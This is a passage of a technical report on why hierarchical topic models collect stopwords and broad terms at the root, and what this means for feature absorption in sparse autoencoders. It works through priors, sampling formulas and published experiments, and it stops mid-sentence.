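# Shared vocabulary at the root of hierarchical topic models, and its bearing on feature absorption in sparse autoencoders

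## What does it mean for a word to belong to a parent topic or a child topic?

A topic model is a statistical model that explains the words in a large collection of documents using a much smaller number of recurring themes, called topics. In a hierarchical topic model, the topics form a tree, with general ones near the top and specialised ones further down. The model infers which node of the tree each word in each document came from. A paper on yeast genetics contains words found in any scientific paper ("the", "results"), words common to genetics ("gene") and a few specific to yeast research. Some of these words clearly belong at the top or bottom of the tree, but many others could be explained about equally well by either of two nodes, and the choice then depends on assumptions built into the model.

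Researchers who study how language models work face a choice that looks similar. They use sparse autoencoders to split a model's internal signals into separate concepts. Sometimes the component for a general concept does not activate because a more specific component has taken over its content, which is called feature absorption. Topic modellers met their version of this problem years earlier, but how well their experience applies to autoencoders depends on how alike the two kinds of model are.

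### Topics and mixtures

In the technical sense, a topic is a probability distribution over a vocabulary, in which every word gets a probability and the probabilities add up to one. In *Probabilistic Topic Models*, Steyvers and Griffiths extracted 300 topics from more than 37,000 passages of educational text. One of them gives "doctor" a probability of 0.074, "patient" 0.061 and "hospital" 0.049. The model doesn't label its topics, so a person names this one "medicine" after reading its most probable words.

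The best-known flat model, in which no topic stands above another, is latent Dirichlet allocation, or LDA. Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, describe a document as a mixture of topics and give a procedure that could have produced it. First the document receives its topic proportions, say 70% medicine and 30% law. Then, for each word position, the procedure picks a topic at random according to those proportions and picks a word at random from that topic. Word order plays no part. If θₖ is the share of topic k in the document and βₖ(w) is the probability that topic k gives to word w, the chance of seeing w at any position is

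P(w) = Σₖ θₖ βₖ(w).

Fitting the model means running this procedure backwards. Given only the words, an algorithm searches for topics and proportions that would have made them likely. Blei and his co-authors fitted 100 topics to about 16,000 newswire articles, then applied the model to a new article about grants from the Hearst Foundation to arts institutions in New York. Four topics, which they named Arts, Budgets, Children and Education, accounted for most of the article. But the model assigned the words of the name "William Randolph Hearst Foundation" to several topics, when ideally they would share one.

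"Belonging" therefore has two senses. A word in the vocabulary can belong to many topics at once, since it may have a high probability in several of them. Steyvers and Griffiths use the example of "bank", which is probable both in a topic about money and in a topic about rivers. But each occurrence of a word comes from exactly one topic, and the probability that it came from topic k is proportional to θₖ βₖ(w). If a document is half money and half rivers, and "bank" has a probability of 0.3 in the money topic and 0.1 in the river topic, then each "bank" in that document came from the money topic with probability 75%.

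### What the Dirichlet prior does

LDA starts with a prior, which specifies how plausible each topic mixture is before any data come in. This prior is a Dirichlet distribution. Each draw from it is a list of proportions that add up to one, and so a possible topic mixture. In the simplest version, a single positive number α controls the distribution.

Steyvers and Griffiths explain α as a prior count: the document behaves as if α imaginary words had already come from each topic before anyone read a real one. With K topics, and with n of a document's N words credited to a given topic, the expected share of that topic is

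(n + α) / (N + Kα).

If a document has ten words, all credited to the first of three topics, that topic's expected share is 10.1/10.3, or about 98%, when α = 0.1. When α = 10, its share is 20/40, or 50%, and the other two topics get a quarter each even though no words are credited to them. The larger α is, the closer each document's expected mixture is to even. At α = 1, every mixture is equally plausible before any words are seen, while below 1 the prior gives more weight to mixtures that a few topics dominate.

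Many versions of LDA put a second Dirichlet prior on the word probabilities within each topic. A small parameter value favours topics that concentrate on a few words, and a large value favours topics that spread over the vocabulary. Steyvers and Griffiths found that 0.01 worked well for this second prior and 50 divided by the number of topics for the first, or about 0.17 with 300 topics. As the number of words in the data grows, the data usually outweigh the prior. But where two explanations fit the data equally well, more data of the same sort does not separate them, and the prior keeps its influence.

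### The tree, the path and the level assignment

Some words appear in nearly every document, so they do not fit the picture of a document as a mixture of themes. The extreme case is stopwords, which are very frequent words with little subject content, such as "the" or "of". Wallach, Mimno and McCallum note in *Rethinking LDA* that these words tend to dominate all the topics of an ordinary LDA model, so practitioners usually use a list to remove them beforehand. Words such as "model", "data" and "results" are almost as widespread in machine-learning papers, but deleting them is less attractive because they carry meaning. Stopwords and these broad terms make up the shared vocabulary of a set of documents.

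Arranging topics in a tree provides a possible place for shared vocabulary. *The Nested Chinese Restaurant Process and Bayesian Nonparametric Inference of Topic Hierarchies* (Blei, Griffiths and Jordan, 2007) describes hierarchical LDA, a model in which every node of a tree holds a topic. The top node is the root. A node directly below another is its child, the upper one is its parent, and a node without children is a leaf. Each document follows one path down from the root and can draw its words only from the topics on that path. The document's level proportions are the shares of its words that come from each node on the path. To produce a word, the model picks a level according to these proportions and then picks a word from the topic at that level. The level picked for one word occurrence is its level assignment.

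In an invented example, a tree of scientific abstracts has a root, a genetics node below it and a yeast node below that. One very short abstract follows this path, and each of its words is labeled with its level, starting from 0 at the root.

> The₀ data₀ show₀ that₀ the₀ gene₁ controls₁ the₀ growth₁ of₀ yeast₂.

Seven of the eleven words come from the root, three from the genetics node and one from the leaf. Most of the labels look natural, but "controls" could just as well be labeled 0, for the root, since chemists and economists use the verb too. The rule from the flat model applies here, with levels in place of topics. Suppose the root accounts for 60% of the document's words and the genetics node for 30%, and "controls" has probability 0.002 at the root and 0.004 at the genetics node. The products 0.6 × 0.002 and 0.3 × 0.004 both equal 0.0012. If we ignore the leaf, where the word is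 very rare, this occurrence is as likely to have come from the parent as from the child.

In a real fit, the algorithm has to estimate the probabilities 0.002 and 0.004 from the level assignments it is making at the same time. Each "controls" it assigns to the root makes the root a more likely source for the next one. Abstracts from other branches help shift the word toward the root, because a chemistry paper that uses "controls" cannot have drawn it from the genetics node.

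Blei and colleagues show a real abstract, on an algorithm for the maximum-flow problem, with most of its words labeled by level. "The", "of" and "method" have level 0, "algorithm" has level 1, and "network" and "vertex" have level 2. "Original" and "out" also have level 2, though they are not specialist terms. The labels come from a single state of a random sampling procedure, so each one is only weak evidence of where a word belongs.

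In Blei and colleagues' model, a parent topic holds the terminology that the documents below it share, and its most probable words differ from those of its children. In ordinary hierarchical clustering, by contrast, the algorithm merges similar documents step by step, and a parent summarizes its children, giving high probability to the same words as they do. A word belongs to the parent in Blei and colleagues' model when the parent's distribution, rather than the child's, accounts for its occurrences, though both distributions can give the word some probability.

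### Sparse autoencoders

A language model turns each piece of text into activations, long lists of numbers passed between its layers. Many researchers work on the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions for the few concepts present. Because there are far more concepts than numbers in a list, the directions have to overlap, and looking at the numbers one by one reveals little.

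A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that tries to find the directions. It takes an activation x and computes

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c.

The first line is the encoder, which multiplies x by a matrix of learned weights E, adds a learned offset b, and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The second line is the decoder, which uses another matrix D and offset c to build x̂, an approximation of x. Each entry of z corresponds to one unit of the SAE, called a latent. The matching row of E determines when the latent fires, and the matching column of D is the direction it adds to x̂ when it fires. These weights are separate, so a latent's firing rule and its direction can differ.

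The columns of D form the dictionary, the list of components available for any input. The activations z form the code, which gives the components used for one input and the amount of each. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compare the dictionary to the vocabulary of a natural language, which is large even though any one situation requires only a few words.

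Training adjusts the weights to make the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

as small as possible on average. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The second is the sparsity penalty, known as the L1 penalty, which charges for the total activity of the latents at a rate λ. ReLU already produces some zeros, but without a penalty many latents could remain slightly active on every input. For a toy case, take activations of two numbers and three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and set c to zero. The code (2, 0, 1) produces the approximation (2.6, 0.8). If the true activation is (2.6, 0.9), the squared error is 0.01. With λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.3, and the loss is 0.31.

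Other versions enforce sparsity differently. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replace the L1 penalty with a rule that keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, because, they argue, the penalty also shrinks every activation towards zero. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, still introduce SAEs with the L1 loss but penalise the number of active latents in their own training. For one small model they trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with 80 or 160 active on a typical input.

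In this report, "latent" and "feature" mean different things, although older papers use them interchangeably. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) reserves "latent" for a direction the SAE has learned and uses "feature" for the concepts that supposedly make up the language model's activations. A latent may match a feature well, partly or not at all.

### Parents and children among features

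Features can form a hierarchy through the way they occur together, even though the equations above contain no tree. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) defines one feature as the parent of another if the first is present whenever the second is. For example, "starts with S" is the parent of the feature for the word "short". The reverse is not true, because "sand" also starts with S. In a topic tree, the structure of the model guarantees that the parent is present whenever the child is, because a document can reach a leaf only by passing through the leaf's parent.

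Co-occurrence alone is a weak test of a parent-child relationship, however. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) examines the usual way of finding such pairs among latents, which is to check how often the supposed parent fires when the supposed child does. One latent with no discernible meaning fired on about 20% of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passed as a parent of most of the rarer latents. Another, for expressions of time such as "today" and "morning", was matched with a child that fired on "Republican" and "Democrat". *Tree SAE* therefore also requires the directions of both latents to align partly with the direction of the child's concept.

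### Which component gets the credit?

Both fields have to decide which component gets credit for general content when it always occurs with specific content. Peng and colleagues note that no method can separate two features that occur on exactly the same inputs. They illustrate the incentive to merge features with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and could save effort by coining one word, "sidewalktree". The word becomes awkward when the person has to describe a tree without a sidewalk.

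In a hierarchy, the parent sometimes occurs without the child, and those cases help identify what the parent contributes. But the child never occurs without the parent, so no case shows the child's contribution alone. An SAE can represent "short" with two latents, one for "starts with S" and one for whatever else is special about the word, or with a single latent whose direction contains both. Similarly, a topic tree can assign every occurrence of "controls" to the root, or assign some of the occurrences in genetics papers to the genetics node.

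These descriptions are parallel, but the mathematics differs. Topic models describe word counts, and each occurrence of a word comes from one node. SAEs describe activation vectors, and several latents can contribute to the same vector. Their contributions can partly cancel because directions may have negative entries. Topic proportions must also add up to one, whereas an SAE's code has no fixed total.

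*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2025) connects topic models to SAEs by altering LDA so that each draw adds a small step of random strength along a topic's direction, instead of adding a word. If the steps are very many and very small, each topic's steps all point the same way, and the topics' total strengths are independent of one another, then with suitable priors the most probable explanation of a vector is the one that minimises squared error plus an L1 penalty. Under this interpretation, the sparsity penalty is a prior. But the model has no parent or child topics, so the derivation does not establish that a topic tree and an SAE separate general from specific content for the same reason, which still has to be tested.

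## Why do stopwords and broad terms collect at the root?

*Hierarchical Topic Models and the Nested Chinese Restaurant Process* (Blei, Griffiths and colleagues, 2003) introduced hierarchical LDA with trees of a fixed depth. It drew each document's level proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, much as LDA does with topic proportions. A later version (Blei and colleagues, *Journal of the ACM*, 2010) allows trees of any depth and replaces the Dirichlet with a prior that can favour the upper levels. In both papers, words such as "the" and "of" ended up at the root of trees fitted to scientific abstracts, although the algorithm had no list of stopwords. The shape of the tree explains part of this, and the researchers' settings may explain another part.

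### How the model produces a document

The model randomly draws each node's topic from a Dirichlet prior with parameter η. For each document, it randomly draws a path and then the level proportions, which determine how often the document's words come from each topic on that path.

The path comes from the nested Chinese restaurant process, which sends documents through the tree one at a time, starting at the root. If n − 1 documents have already passed through a node, and nᵢ of them went on to child i, the next document goes to child i with probability nᵢ / (γ + n − 1). It opens a new branch with probability γ / (γ + n − 1), so a larger γ produces more branches. With γ = 1 and nine earlier documents, six in one branch and three in another, the tenth document has a 60% chance of joining the larger branch, a 30% chance of joining the smaller one, and a 10% chance of starting a new one. Documents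 therefore tend to share paths. Two documents that share a node also share every node above it, and all documents share the root.

For the level proportions, the later version uses a method called stick-breaking. The procedure treats the document as a stick of length one. It breaks off a random fraction V₀ for the root, then a fraction V₁ of the remainder for level 1, and so on:

θ₀ = V₀

θ₁ = V₁(1 − V₀)

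θ₂ = V₂(1 − V₀)(1 − V₁).

In a three-level tree, the leaf gets whatever is left after the second break. Each fraction comes from a beta distribution, a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, with parameters mπ and (1 − m)π, where π is a positive number that the researcher sets. The average fraction is m, and a larger π keeps the fractions closer to that average.

At m = 0.5 the expected shares are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on down the tree, or 50%, 25% and 25% in a tree with three levels. At π = 100 the root's share has a standard deviation of about five percentage points. Under the prior, then, nearly every document takes between 40% and 60% of its words from the root.

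### The pressure towards the root

Blei and colleagues explain the upward pressure by noting that every path contains the root and that the level prior tends to give large shares to the early levels. A large part of every document therefore has to come from the root's topic, whatever the document is about. To fit the whole collection well, that topic must give high probability to words that are useful in all the documents. A topic one level down is used only for documents in its own branch, so it can give high probability to their particular vocabulary, and topics further down can be more specialised still.

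Specialised terms at the root make abstracts that don't use them less probable. Suppose, as an invented example, that a tenth of the root's probability goes to neuroscience terms, and that a database abstract has 60 words assigned to the root, none of them neuroscience terms. Removing those terms and spreading their tenth proportionally over the root's other words would make each of the 60 words 1/0.9 times as probable, and the 60 together about 550 times as probable. Every abstract outside neuroscience would become more probable in the same way. A neuroscience node further down can hold the same terms without lowering the probability of the database abstract, which never uses that node.

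This reasoning explains why specialised words stay out of the root better than it explains why general words stay out of the lower nodes. Nothing in the model prevents a lower topic from also giving "the" a high probability. Blei and colleagues wrote in 2003 that their model, unlike earlier hierarchies, does not assume that a parent and its children have similar distributions, so the root may place all of its probability on function words (grammatical words such as "the" and "of") while its descendants place none there. They presented this as something the model allows, and whether it happens depends on the fit.

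### How one word gets its level

Both versions fit the tree with Gibbs sampling. The algorithm starts from some assignment of paths and levels and revises it one piece at a time, holding everything else fixed. It alternates between redrawing a document's path and redrawing the levels of that document's words. It averages over the topics and level proportions instead of estimating them explicitly, so it works with counts.

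For a single word occurrence, the probability of each level is proportional to the product of two factors. One concerns the document. In a three-level tree, let n₀, n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of the document's other words at the three levels, and N their total. The level factor for the root is

(mπ + n₀) / (π + N),

and for level 1 it is

[((1 − m)π + n₁ + n₂) / (π + N)] × [(mπ + n₁) / (π + n₁ + n₂)].

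The leaf gets the rest, so the three add up to one. The level factor is large for levels that already hold many of the document's words and for levels to which the prior assigns a large share. It is the same for every word in the vocabulary.

The other factor concerns the word. If a node currently holds c words from all documents, c_w of them occurrences of the word w, and the vocabulary has V terms, the word factor is

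(c_w + η) / (c + Vη).

The fraction is large where w already makes up a large share of the node's words. Blei and colleagues print only the numerator in their update rule, though they use the whole fraction to estimate the finished topics. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2017) print both parts in *Scalable Inference for Nested Chinese Restaurant Process Topic Models*. The denominator matters because the root usually holds far more words than any other node, so raw counts alone would favour it for many words.

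The abstract on the maximum-flow problem, used as an example earlier, gives realistic numbers for the level factor. Of its 117 labeled words, 79 are at the root, 25 at level 1 and 13 at the leaf. If the algorithm removes one of the root labels and redraws it with m = 0.5 and π = 100, the level factors are 59% for the root, 22% for level 1 and 19% for the leaf.

For the word factor, suppose the root holds 40,000 words, the level-1 node 5,000 and the leaf 1,000. These totals and the word counts in the table below are invented. The vocabulary of 1,539 terms and the η values of 2.0 at the root, 1.0 at level 1 and 0.5 at the leaf are those Blei and colleagues used for the collection containing this abstract.

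| Type of word | Other occurrences at root / level 1 / leaf | Probability of root | Probability of level 1 | Probability of leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopword | 4,500 / 10 / 2 | 99% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Broad term | 40 / 20 / 1 | 40% | 49% | 11% |
| Term with no other occurrences | 0 / 0 / 0 | 24% | 30% | 46% |

The stopword is almost certain to stay at the root. The broad term could be assigned to either level. It occurs twice as often at the root as at level 1, but it makes up a larger share of the smaller level-1 node, which slightly outweighs the root's advantage in the level factor. The last row shows that a top-heavy level prior does not send every word to the root. A term not yet assigned to any node is more probable under a small node, because the imaginary counts from η are a larger share of the total there.

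The table assumes that the stopwords have already collected at the root. To see how they might get there, suppose the algorithm begins by assigning words to levels at random. "The" then makes up, say, 6% of the words at every node, so its word factor is nearly the same everywhere and only the level factor makes the root more likely. A term such as "vertex" is rarer at the root, which mixes graph theory with every other subject. If "vertex" makes up 1% of the words at a graph-theory leaf but only 0.1% at the root, its word factor is about ten times as large at the leaf, which easily outweighs the root's larger level factor.

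So "vertex" tends to leave the root, as do the specialised terms of other fields. The word "the" then makes up a larger share of the words still at the root, and its word factor begins to favour the root as well. In practice the paths change at the same time, and the process is less orderly than this.

### The trees fitted to scientific abstracts

In 2003, Blei and colleagues fitted a three-level tree to 1,717 abstracts from NIPS, a machine-learning conference with a strong neuroscience side at the time. The abstracts contained 208,896 words, with a vocabulary of 1,600 terms. The eight most probable words at the root were "the", "of", "a", "to", "and", "in", "is" and "for". One node at the next level was about neuroscience, with "neurons" and "cortex" among its most probable words, and another was about machine learning, with "algorithm" and "training". The researchers noted approvingly that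 the model had captured the function words without a separate list of them.

Some stopwords still appeared below the root, however. "We" and "on" were among the top eight words of the machine-learning node. One of the leaves had "any" and "if" in its top eight, along with single letters such as "x" and "n", which probably come from mathematical notation. "We" may be unevenly distributed because writing conventions differ between fields, but the paper doesn't investigate why these words appeared at these nodes.

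The later paper describes trees for three collections of abstracts. Blei and colleagues limited each tree to three levels and, before fitting it, removed every term that occurred in five documents or fewer.

| Collection | Years | Abstracts | Vocabulary | Total words | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of the ACM* | 1987–2004 | 536 | 1,539 | 68,000 | 25 |
| *Psychological Review* | 1967–2003 | 1,272 | 1,971 | 136,000 | 52 |
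| *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) | 1991–2001 | 12,913 | 7,200 | 2.3 million | 56 |

In the *Journal of the ACM* tree, "the", "of", "or" and "and" went to the root. The second level separated databases, algorithms, programming languages and networking, and the third divided these further, for example networking into verification and queuing. The *Psychological Review* tree also had function words at the top, with behavioral, social and cognitive psychology below them. Blei and colleagues emphasise the PNAS tree's division into fields such as neuroscience, immunology and enzymology. When they fitted an ordinary LDA model to the *Journal of the ACM* abstracts, function words instead had high probability throughout its topics.

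The lists of top words at each node mostly show stopwords, which are so frequent that they crowd out everything else at the root. The labeled maximum-flow abstract is more informative about broad terms. In it, Blei and colleagues assign "data", "analysis", "concept", "known" and "local" to the root. They assign "structure", "approach", "simple" and "time" to level 1, although papers in every branch of computer science use these words. This splits the phrase "data structure" between two levels. The singular "path" is at the root while the plural "paths" is at level 1, because the model treats them as unrelated terms. Some broad terms therefore collect at the root, but much less reliably than stopwords.

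About 68% of this abstract's labels are at the root, well above the 50% expected under the level prior. Removing rare terms from the vocabulary probably contributes to this. Words such as "preflow" and "augmenting", which are among the most specific in the abstract, have no label, presumably because they occur in too few documents. If they had been kept, some would probably have gone to the leaf.

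The pattern also appears in a far larger collection of 131 million web pages containing 28 billion words, to which Chen and colleagues fitted a five-level tree with 1,722 topics. The tree's root held the most common words, and the level below had general topics such as software, travel and cities. *Topic Grouper* (2019), which proposes a different method that merges clusters of words, likewise says that hierarchical LDA tends to push stopwords towards the root and domain-specific words towards the leaves.

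The rest of the tree is less dependable. In *Analysis and tuning of hierarchical topic models based on Renyi entropy approach*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2021) ran hierarchical LDA ten times at each setting of η on collections that people had already sorted into categories. Runs with identical settings produced very different numbers of topics, often far from the number of human categories, and the researchers concluded that the model cannot be used in real applications.

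That conclusion is about the number of topics, so the set of stopwords at the root could still be stable. It is a bigger problem for broad terms, because whether a branch shares a term depends on which documents the algorithm put in that branch. Blei and colleagues knew in 2003 that the sampler could get stuck in a poor solution, so they restarted it 25 times and kept the run with the highest average posterior likelihood.

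### How much the researchers put in by hand

For the three trees in the later paper, Blei and colleagues chose the settings themselves. They set m = 0.5 and π = 100 for the level proportions, and they state that these values strongly bias the proportions towards the higher levels. In an earlier preprint, they give m as both 100 and 0.5, and they swap m and 1 − m in the formula for the level factor. They corrected both errors in the published version. Neither would have changed the level factors in these experiments, because m must lie between 0 and 1, and the two formulas agree at 0.5.

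Setting π to 100 makes the level prior strong. It has the same effect on the root's share as adding 100 imaginary words to every document, with 50 of them already assigned to the root. The abstracts from the *Journal of the ACM* average about 127 words, so the prior influences the root's share nearly as much as the document's own words do. Adding more documents does not weaken the prior, because each document has its own level proportions and only the words in that document can shift them from the prior.

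Still, the prior alone does not seem to fill the root. In the maximum-flow abstract, after one root label is removed, 67% of the remaining words are root words, and the prior lowers the level factor from 67% to 59%. With the same labels, a weaker prior would have favoured the root more. This is only suggestive, because the algorithm used the strong prior from the start and might have produced different labels without it.

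Blei and colleagues also varied the topic setting η by level, using 2.0 at the root, 1.0 in the middle and 0.5 at the leaves, to encourage many terms in the upper topics and fewer in the lower ones. In 2003 they had used a single η for the whole tree. If η were 0.5 everywhere in the invented example above, the stopword would still go to the root with probability 99%, and the broad term's chance of going there would fall only from 40% to 38%. But the chance for the term with no other occurrences would fall from 24% to 9%. Varying η therefore mainly helps infrequent terms reach the root.

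Blei and colleagues made these choices to explore the collection, and they write that one might try various settings until the tree meets one's needs. To compare the model's predictions with LDA's, they instead put priors on m, π, γ and η, inferred their values from the data, and left the depth unlimited. The same 536 abstracts then gave a tree of about 140 topics instead of 25. This tree would have been a good check on whether function words still collect at the root without hand-picked settings, but Blei and colleagues report only how well it predicted unseen text and do not list its topics.

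Chen and colleagues used a more neutral level prior in tests with four-level trees on newspaper articles and NIPS papers. It was an even Dirichlet prior, equivalent to 0.2 imaginary words at each level. Their models predicted unseen words slightly better than an older program with a stick-breaking prior, and they attribute the difference to the prior. So good predictions do not seem to require a prior that favours the top. But these tests measured only prediction, and the root still had a larger word parameter than the levels below. Chen and colleagues do not state which level prior they used for the 131 million web pages, so the common words at that root do not show whether such words would collect there without a prior that favours the top.

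### A root intended for stopwords

*Nested Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes* (Paisley, Wang and colleagues, 2012) relaxed the rule that a document must follow a single path. The paper's example is an article about an injured athlete, which contains both sports and medical vocabulary. Neither subject is a branch of the other, but a single path forces the model to place one under the other or to create a combined topic. Medical terms then appear in several parts of the tree. The nested hierarchical Dirichlet process, or nested HDP, gives each document access to the whole tree and lets each word follow its own path. A small parameter keeps most of a document's words on similar paths.

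At each node, a word either stops and is drawn from that node's topic or continues to a child. The stopping probability has a beta prior, as in stick-breaking, but Paisley and colleagues set its parameters to 1/3 and 2/3 in their large experiments, so a word is expected to continue two times out of three. This prior mildly favors moving words down the tree, whereas the one for the *Journal of the ACM* trees kept half of them at the root. It is also weak, with about as much influence as one observed word.

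When they varied the prior on Wikipedia articles, the distribution of words over the levels shifted in the expected direction, but not drastically. The prior on the topics' word probabilities had even less influence, because the huge amount of data outweighed it. They point out that settings for individual documents matter more, because only one document's words bear on each.

In a footnote on the older single-path trees, Paisley and colleagues explain that the three levels include a root topic that all documents share and that "is intended to collect stop words". In their own experiments, they added a shared root for three small collections of abstracts that still contained stopwords, drawn from the same journals as in the earlier work. For 1.8 million *New York Times* articles and 2.7 million Wikipedia pages, they removed stopwords beforehand and left out the shared root, so the tree began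 with 20 separate general topics.

In those experiments, a person decided in advance which words were too common to be informative. Any broad terms that remained had to go into one or more of the 20 general topics or the nodes below them. The filter was also incomplete, and Paisley and colleagues note that the Wikipedia topics contained many more function words than the *New York Times* ones.

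## Is it the tree or the prior that gathers common words?

Blei and colleagues' hierarchical model put function words at its root. For comparison, they also fitted a flat LDA model with 50 topics and printed the five most probable words of ten topics chosen at random. "The" is in all ten lists and "of" is in eight. Five of the lists contain only function words, and two of those are identical ("the", "of", "a", "is" and "in").

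The two models also differ in their priors. The level prior in hierarchical LDA reserved about half of each document for the root, whereas the usual LDA prior treats all topics alike, so each of 50 topics has an expected share of 2%. A flat model with a prior that favours some topics over others makes it possible to test the effect of the prior without the tree. Wallach and colleagues built one in 2009. They pointed out that some more elaborate topic models were already known to handle very common words, but that nobody had established whether the structure or the prior was responsible.

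### Four combinations of priors

A symmetric prior gives every topic the same imaginary count α, while an asymmetric prior gives each topic k its own count αₖ, which acts as that topic's weight. The earlier formula for a topic's expected share still applies, with αₖ in place of α and the sum of all the weights in place of Kα.

Wallach and colleagues did not choose the weights or tell the model which topic should hold stopwords. The model learns the weights from the whole collection:

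αₖ = A × (uₖ + a/K) / (U + a).

Here K is the number of topics, A is the total weight, and a is a smoothing constant. The count uₖ measures how widely documents use topic k. It is at least the number of documents that contain the topic and at most the number of words assigned to it. U is the sum of these counts. A topic that many documents already use becomes more probable in the other documents. If a is very large, the counts have almost no effect and every weight returns to A/K, so the model can still use the symmetric prior as a special case.

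The prior on word probabilities within topics can also be symmetric or asymmetric. An asymmetric one makes certain words more probable in every topic. Wallach and colleagues tested all four combinations of symmetric and asymmetric priors on 1,016 patent abstracts about carbon nanotechnology, 540 newsgroup postings and 1,768 *New York Times* articles. They kept stopwords in the patents to make the test harder and removed them from the other two collections. They fitted each combination with 25, 50, 75 and 100 topics, using five sampler runs of 5,000 iterations from different random starting points.

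For the 50-topic models of the patents, they ranked the topics by how much the documents used them and printed those at ranks 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30. The table shows the weights and top words for the two models with a symmetric prior on words.

| Rank by use | Symmetric prior on topic proportions | Asymmetric prior on topic proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.080: a, field, emission, an, electron, the | 0.895: the, a, of, to, and, is, in |
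| 5 | 0.080: a, the, carbon, and, gas, to, an | 0.187: carbon, nanotubes, nanotube, catalyst |
| 10 | 0.080: the, of, a, to, and, about, at | 0.043: sub, is, c, or, and, n, sup |
| 20 | 0.080: of, a, surface, the, with, in, contact | 0.061: fullerene, compound, fullerenes |
| 30 | 0.080: the, a, and, to, is, of, liquid | 0.044: material, particles, coating, inorganic |

"The" and "a" are in all five lists with the symmetric prior, but only in the first with the asymmetric one. This gathering happened in a model without a tree. It is incomplete, since the topic at rank 10 still contains "is", "or" and "and", along with what look like remnants of subscripts and superscripts.

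It also happened with a much weaker prior. The stopword topic here has a weight of less than one, while the prior on the *Journal of the ACM* tree was equivalent to 50 imaginary root words in every document.

Making the word prior asymmetric did not help. When only that prior was asymmetric, every topic had a weight of 0.042, and "the" was again in all five lists. This is unsurprising, because such a prior pulls every topic towards the word frequencies of the whole collection. When both priors were asymmetric, stopwords gathered in a topic with a weight of 1.300, and a second topic, with a weight of 0.257, contained "and", "are", "of" and similar words. In that model, the smoothing constant on the word side grew to a median of about e³⁰, roughly ten trillion, which made the word prior practically symmetric.

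The asymmetric prior on topic proportions also improved predictions. With 50 topics, it raised the average log probability of a word in unseen patents from −6.18 under the fully symmetric model to −6.13, making words about 5% more probable on average.

### Why a cheap topic need not be copied

A document's stopwords can come from a separate stopword topic or from specialised topics that each include them. Suppose half the words in a 100-word abstract about coatings are stopwords. With a separate stopword topic, that topic supplies 50 words and a coatings topic supplies the other 50. Without one, a coatings topic that gives half its probability to stopwords supplies all 100.

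Each word is half as probable under the combined topic as under a dedicated one, so copying makes the abstract less probable by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. But gathering requires the right choice between two topics at all 100 positions, and this costs nearly as much. The two arrangements fit almost equally well, and what remains is mainly the cost of bringing a second topic into the document. If the stopword topic has weight αₛ and the coatings topic has weight α꜀, gathering is more probable than copying by the factor

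2¹⁰⁰ × Γ(50 + αₛ) Γ(50 + α꜀) / [Γ(αₛ) Γ(100 + α꜀)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With both weights at 0.080, as in the symmetric fit to the patents, the factor is 0.054, so copying is about 18 times as probable as gathering. With 0.895 for the stopword topic and 0.044 for the coatings topic, as in the asymmetric fit, the factor is about 15, and gathering wins. These factors multiply over all the abstracts in a collection.

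The calculation leaves out two advantages of gathering common words. With separate copies, the model has to learn the probabilities of "the" and "of" again in every topic, and a combined topic fits badly when the share of stopwords varies between documents. In the symmetric fit, these advantages were evidently not enough to prevent copying.

The learned weights also reinforce themselves, because as more documents use the stopword topic, its weight rises and other documents become more likely to use it. This may explain why common words stay together even when the model has more topics than it needs. Wallach and colleagues took the largest topic in their 25-topic model of the patents and tracked where its words went as they raised the number of topics to 100. With the asymmetric prior on topic proportions, 80% of those words were still in just seven topics, whereas with symmetric priors they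 were spread over many more.

### How well the result holds up

Later tests with stopwords left in were less encouraging. In *Pulling Out the Stops*, Schofield, Magnusson and Mimno (2017) trained models with learned weights on *New York Times* articles and State of the Union addresses. They accept that such weights can isolate stopwords in a few topics, but add that a word as frequent as "the" is still likely to be prominent in many others.

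Schofield and colleagues also compared learned weights with fixed ones. They gave a classifier only the 15 most probable words of each topic and had it identify the main topic of each newspaper article. It was right 47% of the time with learned weights and 63% with fixed ones. Gathering common words into their own topics may partly explain the difference, because when an article's main topic is a stopword topic, its top words occur everywhere and give the classifier little to go on. When the researchers deleted stopwords from the topics after training, accuracy rose to about 70% for both kinds of weights, about the same as when they deleted them before training. Common words seem to have affected the lists of top words far more than the rest of the topics.

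Fan, Doshi-Velez and Miratrix (2017), in *Assessing Topic Model Relevance*, also found that tuning the priors left many stopwords in place. They counted standard stopwords among the 30 most probable words of each of 20 topics. Tuning reduced the share of stopwords from 76% to 38% in posts from online autism forums, but only from 39% to 37% in workplace accident reports. In NIPS conference abstracts, the share rose from 8% to 29%. They describe trying different values of the two prior parameters and keeping the best fit, but do not mention a separate weight for each topic, so their result is stronger evidence against tuning in general than against the asymmetric prior.

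The prior on topic proportions matters less when the common words have already been removed. In *Asymmetric LDA Priors, Christmas Edition*, Řehůřek fitted 100 topics to about 3.7 million Wikipedia documents, once with a symmetric prior and once with learned weights. The vocabulary was a selected list of 7,702 words, and the printed topics contain almost no function words. The learned weights gave slightly better predictions, but Řehůřek saw little difference in the quality of the topics.

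### A background topic with a switch

Another way to gather common words is to build a place for them into a flat model. Chemudugunta, Smyth and Steyvers (2006), in *Modeling General and Specific Aspects of Documents with a Probabilistic Topic Model*, gave each word three possible sources: an ordinary topic, a distribution of "special" words belonging to that one document, or a background topic shared by the whole collection. A switch selects the source for each word. If λ₀, λ₁ and λ₂ are a document's probabilities for the three sources, then

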